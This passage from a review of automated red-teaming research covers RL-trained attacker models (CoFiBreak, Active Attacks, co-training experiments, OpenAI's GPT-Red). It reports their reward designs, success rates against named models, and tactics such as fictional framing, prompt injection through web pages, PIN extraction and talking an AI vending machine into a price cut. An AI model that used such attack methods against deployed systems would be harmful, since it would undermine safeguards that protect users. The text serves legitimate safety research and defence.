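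The NVIDIA researchers had mixed results with a simpler diversity reward, given for attacks that differed from a fixed set written by the untrained model. Without it, the trained attackers' successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's. In one setting, adding the reward slightly lowered success on the training goals but improved both variety and success on new goals. In another, which had a different target and judge and trained for three passes through the data instead of one, training collapsed and the attacker almost never succeeded.

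The researchers couldn't explain the collapse but suggested that better settings might prevent it. Two weaknesses in the variety reward could have contributed. The program added this reward to the success reward, so an attack could earn something for being unusual even if it failed. The variety reward also compared new attacks only with the old set, so an attacker could score well by repeating one attack that was unlike anything in that set.

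CoFiBreak, the attacker that Song and colleagues trained with GRPO, avoids both problems. It pays diversity rewards only to attacks that pass a threshold for effectiveness, and it compares attacks on the same request with one another. A language model first labels the strategies in each attack. If p_ik is the share of strategy k in attack i, and p̄_k is its average share among the effective attacks in the group, the strategy reward is

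R_i = −Σ_k p_ik log p̄_k − 0.3 × H(p_i),

where H(p_i) measures how evenly the attack mixes its strategies. An attack that uses only one strategy has H = 0. It earns about 0.2 if that strategy already has an 80% share of the group and 3.0 if it has a 5% share. A second set of rewards favours attacks whose embeddings differ from others in the group and from those in earlier training steps, after removing the request.

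Song and colleagues trained CoFiBreak against Llama 3.1 8B and replayed its attacks on newer models. To compare variety, they counted the distinct strategies in equal numbers of successful attacks on HarmBench requests. CoFiBreak used 1.9 times as many as SEMA, the strongest baseline, on GPT-5 mini, 1.6 times as many on Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They labelled the attacks using a dictionary of 397 strategies, separate from the seven strategies used in training. Some of the 397 may be near-synonyms, and one conversation can have several labels, so the ratios are more informative than the raw counts.

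This variety didn't lower the success rate much. Within ten attacks per AdvBench request, CoFiBreak succeeded on 98.8% of requests to its training target, compared with 97.1% for SEMA. On Claude Opus 4.6, CoFiBreak reached 71.0%, compared with 36.0% for Crescendo and 24.4% for SEMA. On GPT-5 mini, SEMA did better, with 26.9% against CoFiBreak's 20.0%. The comparison with Crescendo is unfair because the researchers replayed its conversations unchanged, so it couldn't respond to the new target.

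The effectiveness threshold seems to matter. In a test on 30 requests, removing it raised the diversity score from 0.26 to 0.32 but lowered the success rate of a single attack from 67% to 41%.

### Training against a changing target

Another way to discourage repetition is to make old attacks stop working. Active Attacks, a method from Yun and colleagues, periodically trains the target to refuse the successful prompts collected so far, then resets the attacker to its original weights and continues the search. The collected prompts remain in a growing dataset, but the attacker now gets little reward for finding them again.

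Yun and colleagues added this procedure to GFlowNet training, which tries to sample prompts in proportion to their reward instead of maximising it. They then trained targets on prompts generated with and without the procedure, and attacked each target with the other version's prompts. Prompts generated with the procedure got past the target trained on the ordinary version's prompts 31.28% of the time, while attacks in the opposite direction succeeded 0.07% of the time. They present this as an improvement of more than 400 times, but that ratio compares attacks on different targets and is unstable because its denominator is so small. The 31% figure is more meaningful because it shows that the ordinary attacker had missed many weaknesses. The procedure added only about 6% to the training time, and variety stopped increasing after about five rounds of retraining the target.

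Co-training also changes the target, but it usually keeps the attacker's weights from one stage to the next. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) alternately trained an attacker and a defender (the target model) with GRPO. The attacks became strong but tended to lose variety, and two recent techniques for preventing this collapse didn't solve the problem.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (November 2026), Tava tried to reproduce the loss of variety with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker and a small Phi-4 defender. Tava rewarded the attacker only for successful attacks. The main measure was the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker. Before training, Tava decided to count a loss of variety only if this ratio and its whole 95% confidence interval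 were below 0.75. The attacker also had to remain effective, with a first-attempt success rate at least ten points above its starting rate.

All three runs failed to meet the criterion after 4 and 8 rounds of co-training, and all three met it after 12:

| After 12 rounds | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety retained | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Variety retained, adjusted for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
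| First-attempt success, before and after | 4%, 85% | 0%, 58% | 0%, 77% |
| Hypothetical framing as a share of successes | 79% | 63% | 32% |

The evidence for some loss of variety is good, but the size of the loss is less certain. Tava decided to stop at round 12 after earlier measurements had fallen below the threshold, which makes the confidence intervals too optimistic. The attacks also grew longer, about doubling in length in two of the runs, and longer attacks tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava later adjusted for length, all three intervals extended above 0.75 but stayed below 1.

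The table also shows that embedding distance can miss differences in strategy. Runs 1 and 3 kept the same share of their original variety by this measure, but their successful attacks differed. Hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, accounted for 79% of successes in Run 1, while successes in Run 3 were spread across several strategies.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compared co-training with training against a fixed defender to find out where the narrowing starts. After 12 attacker updates, the attacker retained 0.89 of its variety with co-training and 0.50 with the fixed defender. A changing defender therefore seems to delay the loss, although each condition had just one run. In the earlier experiment, runs with the same setup already ranged from 0.79 to 1.08 after eight updates. The gap between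 the two conditions is larger than that range, but more runs could change it considerably.

The follow-up also supports the explanation based on a simple success reward. Even with a fixed defender, attacks that most resembled earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures. Successful attacks were less varied than the full set from the first update onwards. Limits on the amount of training data and the size of each update had little effect. Tava would still need to change only the reward to show that it causes the narrowing.

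### Self-play at scale: GPT-Red

GPT-Red, OpenAI's internal attacker, learns against many defenders at once. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained it from GPT-5.5, using roughly as much computation as OpenAI spends on the main RL stage of a recent production model. They wanted it to work on new models and tasks (generalisation), use different kinds of attack for the same goal (diversity), and change only what a real attacker could control (validity).

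Training uses self-play, in which attacker and defenders improve against each other:

1. The program picks a task, a defender, a harmful goal and a place for the attack, such as one web page that the defender will read.
2. GPT-Red drafts attacks and tests them on the defender. After each test, it may receive the defender's actions, token probabilities and comments from judge models.
3. It submits a final attack, and automatic checks give it a reward of 0 if the attack breaks the rules.
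4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the original task.
5. The program updates both models.

With only one defender, early attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths pushed the attacker to look for each one's weakness. When the researchers trained an early version against nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. This shows that the attacker adapted to its target, but it could still have repeated similar attacks against any one defender. Wallace and colleagues judge variety within one task by reading the attacks and don't report a diversity score. OpenAI won't release GPT-Red (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*), so outsiders can't measure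 the variety of its attacks.

Wallace and colleagues also tested whether an untrained attacker did better by refining its attempts or by starting fresh each time. With the same number of target calls, it succeeded more often when it made its attempts in sequence and received feedback than when it made them independently, and the advantage grew with the number of calls. The result on Gemini was the opposite, but the attacker in this study received much richer feedback and could write code to organise its search. Some of the tasks also allow partial progress. For example, when a defender had to protect a secret PIN, GPT-Red learned to narrow down the possible numbers over several queries.

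On scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human participants when it couldn't test its attacks first, and better when it could. GPT-Red did best. On ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 kept pace with GPT-Red on the easier ones but stalled on the harder ones, while GPT-Red continued to find new attacks. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red also manipulated an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office into cutting a price to $0.50.

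OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The researchers trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on some types of task left out of training entirely. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out test, and 89% in its best one. When GPT-Red attacked it directly in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. It resisted 95.9% of attacks in which planted text imitates the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

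The two models differ in many other ways, so GPT-Red may not be the only cause of the improvement. A separate experiment with a smaller model provides clearer evidence. Defenders that trained against a self-play attacker became more robust than those that trained against an untrained one, even when the untrained attacker could test and refine its attacks.

The result of under 4% needs some caution because GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and the test, so GPT-5.6 may have learned to recognise GPT-Red's style. The model also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, apart from one that the grader had wrongly marked as a success. That suggests the robustness extends beyond GPT-Red's style, but the people who wrote those attacks had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

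### Effects on safety estimates and defenders

A single-try success rate can hide a loss of variety. Suppose there are five framings, and each always works on a different fifth of the requests. An attacker that uses only one of them succeeds on 20% of requests, however many tries it gets. An attacker that rotates through all five also succeeds 20% of the time on the first try, but reaches 100% after five. A developer who tested only with the first attacker would conclude that 80% of the requests were safe.

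Narrow attacks can also exaggerate the benefit of a fix. In Tava's first run, blocking hypothetical framing would have stopped 79% of the successful attacks in the last batch, even if every other weakness remained. The success rate alone did not show this, because by the end all three attackers succeeded against the original defender on every test request within eight tries.

Different models also have different weaknesses. Song and colleagues found that the most common strategy in successful attacks was fictional framing on GPT-5 mini and step-by-step requests on Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker that relied only on fictional framing could therefore make Claude Opus 4.6 look safer than it is.

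A defender trained on narrow attacks may learn to refuse only those. Yun and colleagues collected 1,024 prompts from each of several attackers, used each set to train nine larger models, and tested the trained models against attacks from all the methods. Qwen2.5 14B resisted 76% of attacks after training on prompts from an untrained attacker, 62% after training on prompts from the ordinary GFlowNet attacker, and 98% after training on prompts from Active Attacks. The ordinary GFlowNet prompts gave less protection than the untrained attacker's prompts on five of the nine models. Llama 3.1 8B was a clear exception, resisting more than 99% of attacks after training on prompts from either the ordinary GFlowNet attacker or Active Attacks. Each defender faced some test attacks that resembled its own training data, so all of them probably look more robust than they would be against an unfamiliar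 attacker.
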